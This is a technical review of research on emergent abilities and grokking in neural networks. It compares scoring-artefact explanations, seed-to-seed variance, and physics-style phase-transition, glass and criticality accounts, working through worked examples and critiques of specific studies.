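### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and describes the change as a phase transition. The paper collects dozens of examples and plots the main ones against training compute on a logarithmic axis. On one arithmetic test, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 family stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations.

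Wei and colleagues knew that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving among models that scored near chance. They considered exact matching at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer entirely right. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data might lower it.

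A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) generalized the argument about scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They extended the p^10 calculation to answers of any length, used it to predict how results should change with the measure, and tested the predictions on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy jumped when the answers had four or five digits, but progress was smooth when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or changed. With a larger test set, even the smallest model did better than chance on accuracy.

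Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice marking. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two measures. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice marking disappeared under the Brier score, which is stronger evidence that the choice of measure can produce a jump. They also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild images, and the error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

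Critics replied that some jumps remain when the measure is changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation from French to English among the tasks on which performance is still discontinuous under continuous measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for emergence, which divides the range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a typical step of 10, which gives 8.5. This is too low to count as emergent, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

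*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a Chinese equivalent, performance began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a certain value. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. But a score can begin to rise at a threshold without jumping there, so this pattern is compatible with a continuous transition or a crossover.

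The disagreement is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests, since Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Changing the measure could not settle the disagreement, because most of the curves showed only one training run at each model size.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, varying the random seed while keeping the model size fixed. They used 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting task was to write out all the numbers between two given ones. For counting, they trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested on 40. To succeed, a network therefore had to learn a procedure that works beyond the training lengths.

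At many network sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high, which explains how one experiment could supply evidence for both sides of the debate. When Zhao and colleagues followed one seed number through all the sizes in the counting task, accuracy jumped, but with another seed number it rose almost in a straight line. They point out that the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on a curve is a separate random draw.

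Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at four increasing network sizes is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The average score rises gradually, from 24% to 36%, 44% and 56%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 80% between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 39% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and where it appears is a matter of luck. About half the time, the score would drop at least once as size increases.

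Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of pattern in the addition task. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain width or depth, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly changed gradually. The distribution itself also changed abruptly once, when a cluster of highly successful runs appeared at 3 layers, or at 2 attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the usual result only at a larger size, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a network has to be.

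In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider because the chance that a run succeeded did the same. The successful runs kept improving with width.

Exact matching is very strict on such long answers, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged these values over the test. The clusters remained, although the failed runs in the counting task were more spread out. However, a continuous measure can also create clusters if it is steep. Suppose runs differ in a hidden skill that follows a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × skill)). About two-thirds of the runs would score below 0.1 or above 0.9. A loss is a better check on failed runs because it keeps rising as they get worse instead of levelling off. An empty gap between two clusters is stronger evidence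 than two peaks, because no rescaling of the score can put runs into the gap.

### The same pattern in language models

For larger models, Zhao and colleagues used the trained 0.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole network on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They ran this with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture.

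When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on the exam. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not produce valid answers. The two clusters therefore separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that did not, though some runs in the upper cluster also recovered knowledge of the subjects.

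Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters at 10% when they measured the loss on the answers. They applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. The distribution of general language-modelling loss across 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so ordinary variation in training does not explain the split.

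The model with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or better in every run at 10%, and its scores formed two clusters only in mixtures with fewer MMLU questions. Those results are less certain, because an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for that model. Still, they suggest more data can make up for a smaller model, as Wei and colleagues expected.

The main limitation is that all the runs of a given size started from the same pretrained network, with only the top replaced. The experiment therefore shows how reliably a mostly trained network relearns a skill. Fully pretraining each model separately could produce more variation or less.

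Another experiment trained transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. For "The cat that can swim will eat", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Will the cat that can swim eat?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the cat that swim will eat?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. On test questions that distinguished the rules, the 3-layer runs clustered around 70% correct. With 6 layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero, so nearly every network applied one rule consistently, but the seed influenced which one.

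### Two clusters and two phases

Near a first-order transition, a small sample of matter can alternate between two phases, so a histogram of its order parameter has two peaks. Changing the temperature makes one peak grow and the other shrink, while both stay in roughly the same place. The histograms for addition and MMLU change in a similar way as the networks get larger or the data mixture changes.

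In the physical case, one system passes back and forth between the phases, so the relative sizes of the peaks measure the difference in free energy. But each trained network contributes a single point and stays there, so an 80% success rate across seeds only measures how often training from random starting weights succeeds. It doesn't show that success has the lower free energy.

Two clusters can also appear when all runs go through the same change at different times. Suppose every run eventually learns the task, the rise in performance takes 500 steps, and it starts at a random point between steps 20,000 and 40,000. At step 30,000, nearly half the runs would have finished learning, half would not have started, and only 2.5% would be in between. The simplest way to check for this is to continue training the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps on counting and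 30,000 on addition. That was enough to fit the lengths used in training, but some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more steps.

Even permanent clusters do not require a barrier. A ball released near the top of a ridge rolls down one side or the other without having to climb. Cooling a magnet repeatedly through a continuous transition would likewise produce two clusters, one for each sign of the magnetisation. The two grammar rules could be alternatives of this kind.

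Transitions across model scale are particularly hard to classify. Networks of different sizes are different systems, so a change in the most common outcome reveals little about how any one network changed during training. Researchers would also need a finite-size test to show that the change is a true transition.

### Pretraining runs that differ only in seed

Hundreds of full pretraining runs would be very expensive, but a few research groups have trained smaller sets. The most detailed is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends Pythia, a public family of language models. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints saved over the 143,000 steps of each run. Earlier sets included 25 BERT models, ten GPT-2 models and ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights, but the Llama-2 checkpoints are not public.

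Ten seeds can show that some runs succeed and others fail when three seeds would often miss it. If 20% of runs succeed, all three runs will have the same outcome 52% of the time, while all ten will have the same outcome 11% of the time. Estimating the success rate takes many more runs. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, whereas 40 successes in 80 runs narrow the range to about 39–61%.

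The Pythia runs had very consistent average accuracy on standard tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the 50, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their training loss. At every size, most of the improvement came after about step 1,000. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same questions. On two of the tests, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

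In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same checkpoints but tracked individual prompts. One prompt contained a sequence followed by a copy missing its last item, which the model had to supply. The training step at which the correct token became the most likely varied greatly between seeds. Some of the small models never reached that point, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million weights. The larger models also tended to learn the task earlier.

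This jump appeared in a continuous measure, the probability of the right token, which stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a steady rise over 900 steps could look instantaneous.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a change inside the models. They replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads in the checkpoint just before a jump with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the new ability, which is good evidence that the jump was not an artefact of scoring. But performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different steps, even though the prompts relied on many of the same heads. Average performance over many prompts therefore rises more gradually than performance on any one of them, which helps to explain why the benchmark averages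 in *PolyPythias* look so regular.

They reproduced this in a small transformer that had to compute 16 output bits, each from three of the 16 input bits. The total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. When they plotted the loss on each output bit separately, each drop corresponded to the network learning the rule for one bit. With different seeds, the network learned the rules in different orders and at different times.

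These models all have fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks are simple. The results are good evidence that some abilities appear abruptly in individual runs. But the copying task showed how much the timing varies only because there were ten runs at each size.

### A claimed transition in a small language model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition visible on a linear time axis. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights, using five seeds, to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. At regular intervals during training, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. They tracked the average length of correct words and the number of distinct correct and incorrect words.

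They also split the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. Their main order parameter was the variance of these counts divided by the mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events with no upper limit on the count. It is lower when the counts are more regular.

The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words moved the opposite way. Between about steps 230 and 250, several of the measures changed direction or rose quickly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked near step 250 before falling sharply. The loss curves stayed smooth. Hong and Hong interpret the temporary increase in errors as a sign that the network was crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition.

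The exchange of ratios is weak evidence for this, because a gradual improvement would also produce it. A window always contains 21 words, so the Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution was from a Poisson distribution, but that distance depends on p in much the same way, so it is not independent confirmation.

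A steady rise in p would not explain why the ratio for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 near the proposed transition, so this change is worth checking against a binomial baseline. The peak in incorrect words may have a simpler explanation, because a network that has just begun to write longer words can misspell them in more ways. The smooth loss curves show no sign of a barrier in the loss.

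The study covers one architecture, one model size and one small data set. Hong and Hong list tests of finite-size scaling and of the order of the transition as future work. Without these tests, the period of rapid change in the generated text could easily be a crossover rather than a phase transition.

### Forecasting from loss and scale

Developers care about jumps partly because they want to predict what a larger model will be able to do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes two-stage forecasts, in which researchers predict the loss from the training compute and then the test score from the loss. It notes that emergent abilities and noisy measures often break these trends. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes reliably predicting test performance as an unsolved problem.

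Better measurement can help when the jump comes from the scoring. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses PassUntil, a method that samples answers repeatedly until one is correct. This can reveal very low success rates in small models, which researchers can then extrapolate from. The smallest network in the table above would need about 22,000 attempts per success, but its success rate would lie on the same smooth curve as the others.

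Repeated sampling from one model cannot show how much another training run would differ. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the distribution of general loss had one peak while the distribution of MMLU results had two, which suggests that a forecast based only on general loss would miss the split. A useful forecast includes both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of success, no individual network would get the average score of 56%.

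The timing of some abilities is much more regular. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on a synthetic language and recorded when each learned to copy repeated sequences. The earliest did so at step 5,650 and the latest at step 7,400, a ratio of only 1.31. A rule based on the training loss put the runs in almost the right order, but typically only 50 steps before the ability appeared, when the change was already under way. Howe got about 975 steps of warning by watching for an attention head that this kind of copying depends on, which was possible only because earlier research had worked out how transformers copy repeated sequences.

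## Testing for a phase transition and finding its order

Repeated runs can show that an ability really jumps, but not what kind of change the network went through. A network with an exact solution is a useful starting point because it has a continuous transition at one depth and a first-order transition at another.

### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network applies one layer of weights after another with nothing in between. In the simplest case each layer is a single weight, so the network multiplies its input by the product of L weights. Call this product λ, and suppose that the correct multiplier is η. (These symbols are unrelated to the local learning coefficient and the learning rate.) Training reduces ½(λ − η)² plus a weight-decay penalty. For a given λ, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when every weight equals λ^(1/L), which makes the sum L × λ^(2/L). With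 a coefficient of β/(2L) on each squared weight, the loss is

½(λ − η)² + (β/2)λ^(2/L).

Here λ is the order parameter and β is the control parameter. A network with λ = 0 ignores its input.

The result depends on how steeply the penalty rises from zero. Near λ = 0, the error term falls with slope η. With one layer, the penalty's slope starts at zero, and the minimum is at λ = η/(1 + β). This value shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero, so there is no transition.

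With two layers, the penalty is (β/2)λ, which has a constant slope. The minimum is at λ = η − β/2 until β reaches 2η, and at zero for larger β. For η = 0.8, λ is 0.3 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 1.5 and zero from β = 1.6. In terms of a single weight w, where λ = w², the loss is a constant plus (β/2 − η)w² + ½w⁴. This is the earlier formula for a continuous transition, r m² + ½m⁴, with m = w and r = β/2 − η.

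With three layers, the slope of the penalty is (β/3)λ^(−1/3), which is infinite at zero. A very small λ therefore adds more penalty than it removes error, so zero is a local minimum for every positive β. At any other minimum or maximum, the two slopes must cancel, which requires β = 3λ^(1/3)(η − λ). As λ goes from 0 to η, the right-hand side rises from zero to a peak at λ = η/4, then falls back to zero. Each positive β below the peak therefore has two solutions, of which the smaller is a local maximum and the larger is a second local minimum. For η = 0.8, the peak is β ≈ 1.05, at λ = 0.2, and for larger β the only minimum is at zero.

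The two minima have equal loss when β = λ^(1/3)(2η − λ) also holds. Setting the two expressions for β equal gives λ = η/2 = 0.4 and β ≈ 0.88. At that point the best value of λ jumps from 0.4 to zero.

The orders are named for which derivative of the lowest achievable loss, taken with respect to β, jumps at the transition. With three layers, the first derivative jumps from 0.27 to zero at β ≈ 0.88, so the transition is first-order. With two layers, the first derivative reaches zero continuously and only the second derivative jumps, so physicists also call this continuous transition second-order.

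### Raising the weight decay and lowering it again

Suppose a researcher trains each network with β = 0, raises β slowly to 1.7 and lowers it again, without any noise. For η = 0.8, λ takes these values:

| β | Two layers, either direction | Three layers, β rising | Three layers, β falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
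| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β increases, the two networks have the same λ at β = 1.0, so a single measurement there could not tell them apart. Measuring λ again as β decreases does distinguish them. (The two-layer network needs a little noise to move away from exactly zero.) The three-layer network is metastable for β between 0.88 and 1.05, and its loss drops from 0.36 to 0.32 when it leaves the metastable state. The lowest achievable loss never jumps, so a sudden change in a network's loss is a sign that it had been stuck.

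As β decreases, the zero state stays a local minimum until β reaches zero. Even slight noise would restart learning before then, because the height of the hump shrinks roughly as β³/(54η²) when β is small. The height is 0.022 at β = 0.88 and 0.00003 at β = 0.1.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the connection between depth and order for linear networks with many weights per layer and random noise in their neurons. They count hidden layers, so their depth 1 means two layers of weights. In one experiment, they started the weights near zero and added noise to gradient descent. The loss fell steadily in networks with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it rose slowly and then dropped sharply, as it would if noise had to push the weights over a hump in the loss.

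They had no formula for the transition point in deeper networks. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives one for any depth, along with the point where the non-zero solution vanishes. The paper states the coefficient per layer, so its values for the three-layer example are 0.295 and 0.351. The second point is 1.19 times the first with three layers, 1.41 times with four and 2.9 times with ten, so deeper networks can get stuck over a proportionally wider range of weight decay. Each independent pattern in the data has its own transition. For patterns of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the three-layer transitions are at β ≈ 1.11, 0.54 and 0.24, so as weight decay gradually falls, a network can support the strongest pattern first. The exact results require plentiful data and inputs whose main directions line up with the patterns.

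Experiments agree with the theory about depth. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, raised β in small steps, continuing training from the previous weights each time. On small regression tasks, the error rose smoothly in networks with one hidden layer and jumped in networks with two. (The paper's abstract swaps the two orders.) A second transition appeared when they added a second output to the task.

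Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, did the same with handwritten-digit classifiers that had two hidden layers of 128 units. The error jumped at five main points, which were the same in three networks trained from different starting weights. At each point, the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits. This is good evidence that first-order transitions occur in ordinary nonlinear networks and involve identifiable abilities.

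But the researchers set β themselves and trained to convergence at every value. Their transitions determine which abilities a network can keep at a given weight decay, not when a network with a fixed weight decay will acquire them. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* tries to connect the two by treating grokking as an escape from one of these trapped states. In its linear network, the gap between training and test error does close late and abruptly, but the network never memorises anything.

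### Comparing systems of different sizes

Nobody has an exact solution for a transformer that groks, so researchers have to rely on measurements of finite networks. Condensed-matter physicists interpret such measurements through finite-size scaling, which compares systems of several sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, apply the procedure to grokking in this order:

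1. Choose a size variable and an order parameter.
2. Check that the change gets steeper with size, and that a statistic called the Binder cumulant has the same value for all sizes at one setting of the control parameter.
3. Test whether the largest fluctuations keep growing with size or level off.
4. Only then ask whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

A claim of a phase transition can fail at any step. For example, if the fluctuations level off, the change is a crossover and has no order to determine.

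The Binder cumulant is U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements of the order parameter m. In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve centred on zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. In a cold magnet, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, and U is 2/3. U gets closer to these values of 0 and 2/3 in larger magnets, so it is lower on the hot side of the transition and higher on the cold side. The curves of U against temperature for different sizes therefore cross, and at a continuous transition the crossings converge to a single temperature as size increases.

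At a first-order transition, U can instead become negative. Suppose that 10% of measurements give m = 1, the ordered state, and the rest give m = 0. The averages of m² and m⁴ are then both 0.1, so U = 1 − 0.1/0.03 ≈ −2.3. Physicists take a negative dip in U that deepens with system size as a sign that two phases coexist.

### The results for modular addition

Bi and colleagues chose the prime p as the size variable, rejecting width and depth because changing those would change the network itself. In addition modulo p, a larger p means more symbols and a larger addition table. The control parameter was the fraction of the table used for training.

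They compute their order parameter from the signals in the network's last hidden layer on examples kept out of training. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others. The score is 0 if the top five directions hold half of the variance, 2.2 if they hold 90%, and 4.6 if they hold 99%. It rises when a network replaces diffuse signals with a few regular patterns, as networks do when they learn modular addition.

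All runs used a two-layer transformer of width 128, a weight decay of 1.0 and at most 40,000 steps, with 50 seeds for each combination of prime and data fraction.

| | Broad sweep | Follow-up near the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Data fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Training runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
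| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| ΔAIC in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The change grew steeper as p increased, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size in either sweep. Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the largest variance across seeds at each prime. One was a power of p, which grows without limit, and the other was a constant times 1 − exp(−bp), which levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a fit by its squared errors and its number of adjustable values, and lower is better. Both curves have two adjustable values, so the difference in their scores, ΔAIC, depends only on the errors. If each prime supplies one data point, a ΔAIC of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had 2.4 times the total squared error of the power curve, and 16.8 means 16 times as much.

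Bi and colleagues say they have evidence for a transition but not for its order. The broad sweep suggested a continuous transition. In the follow-up, U became negative at the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition, but the scores of the 50 seeds at those primes formed a single cluster instead of the two expected of a first-order transition. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar but somewhat weaker results in the broad sweep, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431.

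### How strong the evidence is

The procedure is a clear improvement on fitting a curve to one run, but several of its inputs are open to doubt.

The network's width is fixed at 128, which is more than twice the number of symbols at p = 53 but only about a third of it at p = 397. All six primes in the follow-up exceed 128, so a shortage of capacity could contribute to the change that appears there. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that this would happen at much larger p, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a reason to suspect it could happen at smaller p. In its experiments, the range of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as p rose, and at p = 193, 197 and 199 no tested size showed a delay in all ten seeds.

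The range of sizes is small. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest in the broad sweep and 2.7 times in the follow-up. Only two of the follow-up's six primes, 307 and 397, were not already in the broad sweep. The crossing is also less certain than the small spread suggests, since an appendix gives 0.411 for the same broad sweep when the crossings are chosen differently.

The levelling curve is steepest at p = 0 and flattens from there, so it can't fit fluctuations whose growth speeds up before levelling off. Rejecting this one rival model therefore doesn't rule out every crossover.

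The measure of fluctuations is also a problem. Physicists multiply the variance of m by the size of the system, because the variance of an average over independent parts shrinks as the number of parts grows. Bi and colleagues multiply by the number of seeds, which is 50 at every prime. Since this factor is constant, the growth they found is in the variance itself. Their order parameter has no upper limit, so its variance could grow simply because networks trained on larger tables reach higher scores.

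The negative U is also weaker evidence than it looks, for a similar reason. In a magnet, symmetry fixes the zero of m, but the zero of this score is just the point where five directions hold half of the variance. Suppose 48 runs score 1 and two runs score 6. Then U is −2.1. Adding 2 to every score doesn't change the pattern of runs, but it changes U to +0.36. Bi and colleagues recognise that the usual values of U don't apply to their score and interpret the negative values only qualitatively. The example also shows how U can be negative without their test finding two clusters, since the test required a balanced number of runs on each side of the gap and the split here is 48 to 2.

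**The fixed training budget** is the most serious weakness, because it could produce a boundary where there is no transition. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured grokking times in 384 configurations of a simpler network and found that the time is roughly proportional to the amount of data to the power −2.04. By that rule, if a run with 50% of the table needs 20,000 steps, a run with 35% needs about 41,000 and would be counted as a failure under a 40,000-step limit. The same budget also gives fewer passes through the data as p grows. With batches of 512 and 40% of the table, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes at p = 53 but only 325 at p = 397.

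All 50 seeds at each setting used the same random split of the table, so the fluctuations don't include any variation from which examples the network is trained on.

### A first-order theory

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents the best-developed case for a first-order transition. Its theory describes networks trained to equilibrium with random noise of equal strength on all the weights, so the temperature is well defined. The control parameters are the amount of data, the noise level and the width of the network, not training time.

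In the main example, a network learns a target with a linear part and a cubic part, both depending on the same direction in the input. Each hidden neuron has its own order parameter, which measures how far its incoming weights point in that direction. The theory gives the probability of each value of the order parameter, and the negative logarithm of this probability acts as a free energy. When the data are few or the noise is strong, the free energy has a single minimum at zero. With more data or less noise, two further minima near +1 and −1 become exactly as low as the one at zero.

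The neurons do not all move to the new minima at once. Each neuron that moves reduces the remaining error, which reduces the advantage of moving for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour under compression, where droplets form and relieve the pressure that produced them. Over a range of settings, one network therefore contains both specialised and unspecialised neurons.

They tested this with 200 networks, starting from 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The cubic part began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18. When they scaled up the width, inputs and data together, the onset became sharper and the distribution of neurons came closer to the prediction. This finite-size test has an advantage over the one for modular addition because the theory specifies how width, inputs and data should grow together.

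Its relevance to grokking is less secure. To make the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues replaced sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They say this removes the gap between training and test performance, though an appendix shows such a gap in networks with limited data. Their theory of modular addition, worked out for p = 401, uses the whole addition table, so there are no unseen examples. It also adds a penalty on the weights to simplify the mathematics. The theory predicts a mixed phase between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175, across which the error shrinks by 30%.

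This theory also means that a first-order transition could have produced the single cluster that Bi and colleagues found. They recorded one score per network. If the two phases coexist among the neurons of each network, every network near the transition could have a similar score, and the 50 seeds would form one cluster.

### Grokking as a slowly relaxing glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the first-order account in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* A glass forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into a crystal, so they stay disordered and rearrange extremely slowly. In the paper's analogy, the optimiser lowers the training loss so fast that the network reaches a memorised solution. The network then moves only slowly towards a general one, because the gradients are tiny once the loss is low.

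Zhang and colleagues measured entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weights, for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They used a one-layer transformer on two tasks that it groks, x + y and x² + y, with p = 67 and half of each table for training. Their sampling method keeps a running estimate of the entropy and steers the weights away from combinations it has already visited often, until it visits all of them about equally. This took 60 million updates for x + y and 80 million for x² + y.

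At low training loss, they found no dip in entropy between poor and good test accuracy. Networks that generalise took up most of the volume, but ordinary training passed through a region of much lower entropy. The most common test accuracy also changed continuously as the training loss fell. When they fixed the overall size of the weights at a value known to suppress grokking, training stayed close to the maximum-entropy curve, as a slowly cooled liquid stays close to equilibrium.

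A system can relax slowly even without an energy barrier. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* solves a model in which particles occupy boxes and every empty box lowers the energy. The model has no equilibrium transition and no energy barriers. Yet at low temperature its energy depends on how fast it was cooled, and it approaches equilibrium extremely slowly.

Even so, the entropy map is not enough to rule out a barrier, although Zhang and colleagues say it is. It counts all the networks with a given loss and accuracy, wherever they are in weight space. Many networks may have 50% test accuracy, but a memorising network may be unable to reach any of them without its loss rising first. The map also treats only the training loss as the energy, leaving out weight decay, which can create or remove barriers, as the three-layer example shows. A first-order transition would also produce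 a continuous curve at a single finite size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may disagree with Rubin and colleagues because the architectures and data differ, and they list the effect of regularisation as an open question.

Later papers differ on the glass account. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on it but notes that the entropy analysis does not describe the dynamics directly. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) argues that memorisation is a metastable regime after all. It reports transitions after about 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 1,000 steps at 0.01, but a higher learning rate would also bring the transition sooner if the network were descending a gentle slope.

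### Self-organised criticality

As grains are added one at a time to a sandpile, it steepens until it produces avalanches of every size, and then it stays that way without anyone adjusting it. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) claims that grokking is another example.

Wang connected the weights of a network in an artificial random graph. Whenever a weight's gradient was among the largest 10%, it passed 30% of its gradient to its neighbours, which could push them over the threshold and create a cascade. The size of the largest cascade grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights. The exponent D was 0.90 before the network learned its task and 1.20 afterwards, so with ten times as many weights, the largest cascade was about 8 times as large before learning and 16 times as large after. With independent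 random gradients, D was 0.99.

This is weak evidence about grokking. The networks, which had between 81 and 2,001 weights, were trained and tested on all four inputs of XOR, so they could not memorise first and generalise later. The threshold always selects a tenth of the weights, so the method itself produces cascades roughly proportional to N, and D = 1 marks the absence of correlations rather than a critical point. Wang cites a companion study that found the same change in a transformer learning addition modulo 59, which is a more relevant test. But a brief crossing during learning is not self-organised criticality in the usual sense, which requires the system to stay at the critical point.

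### Results that would separate the accounts

The four possibilities lead to different expectations near the boundary between runs that generalise and runs that do not:

| | As p grows | As training gets longer | Networks started from generalising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-order transition** | Two groups, of networks or of neurons, with less and less in between | The boundary settles at one data fraction | They keep generalising somewhat below the boundary, while new networks stay stuck somewhat above it |
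| **Continuous transition** | One broad group at the boundary | The boundary settles, most slowly for runs close to it | They end up in the same state as new networks |
| **Glass relaxation** | No fixed pattern, because the result depends on training time | The boundary keeps moving towards smaller fractions | They keep generalising, and new networks drift steadily towards them |
| **Self-organised criticality** | The largest cascades keep growing | Cascades of all sizes persist at many settings | They show the same cascades as new networks |

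The simplest of these experiments is to repeat the follow-up by Bi and colleagues with 160,000 steps instead of 40,000. If the step limit alone sets their boundary, Kataria's rule implies that the boundary would move from a data fraction of 0.42 to about 0.21. Under the steeper rule that Power and colleagues found for permutations, where each percentage point of data changed the time by 40–50%, it would move only to about 0.38. The follow-up's grid was fine enough to detect either shift. If the boundary stayed at 0.42, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't caused by the step limit or by slow relaxation on that timescale.

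If the boundary did stay in place, researchers could test the transition's order by training networks from both sides of it. They would continue training networks that had learned to generalise from 60% of the table, now using only 40%, and compare them with new networks trained on the same 40%. A lasting difference would show hysteresis, but only if the new networks stayed as they were instead of gradually becoming more like the others.

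A further check would be to plot a histogram of how strongly each neuron in a single network responds to its preferred pattern. Under the theory of Rubin and colleagues, the histogram should have two peaks, and the valley between them should deepen as the network, the table and the data grow together. A single peak that broadened and moved gradually away from zero would favour a continuous transition.

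## Testing for nucleation: waiting times and escape barriers

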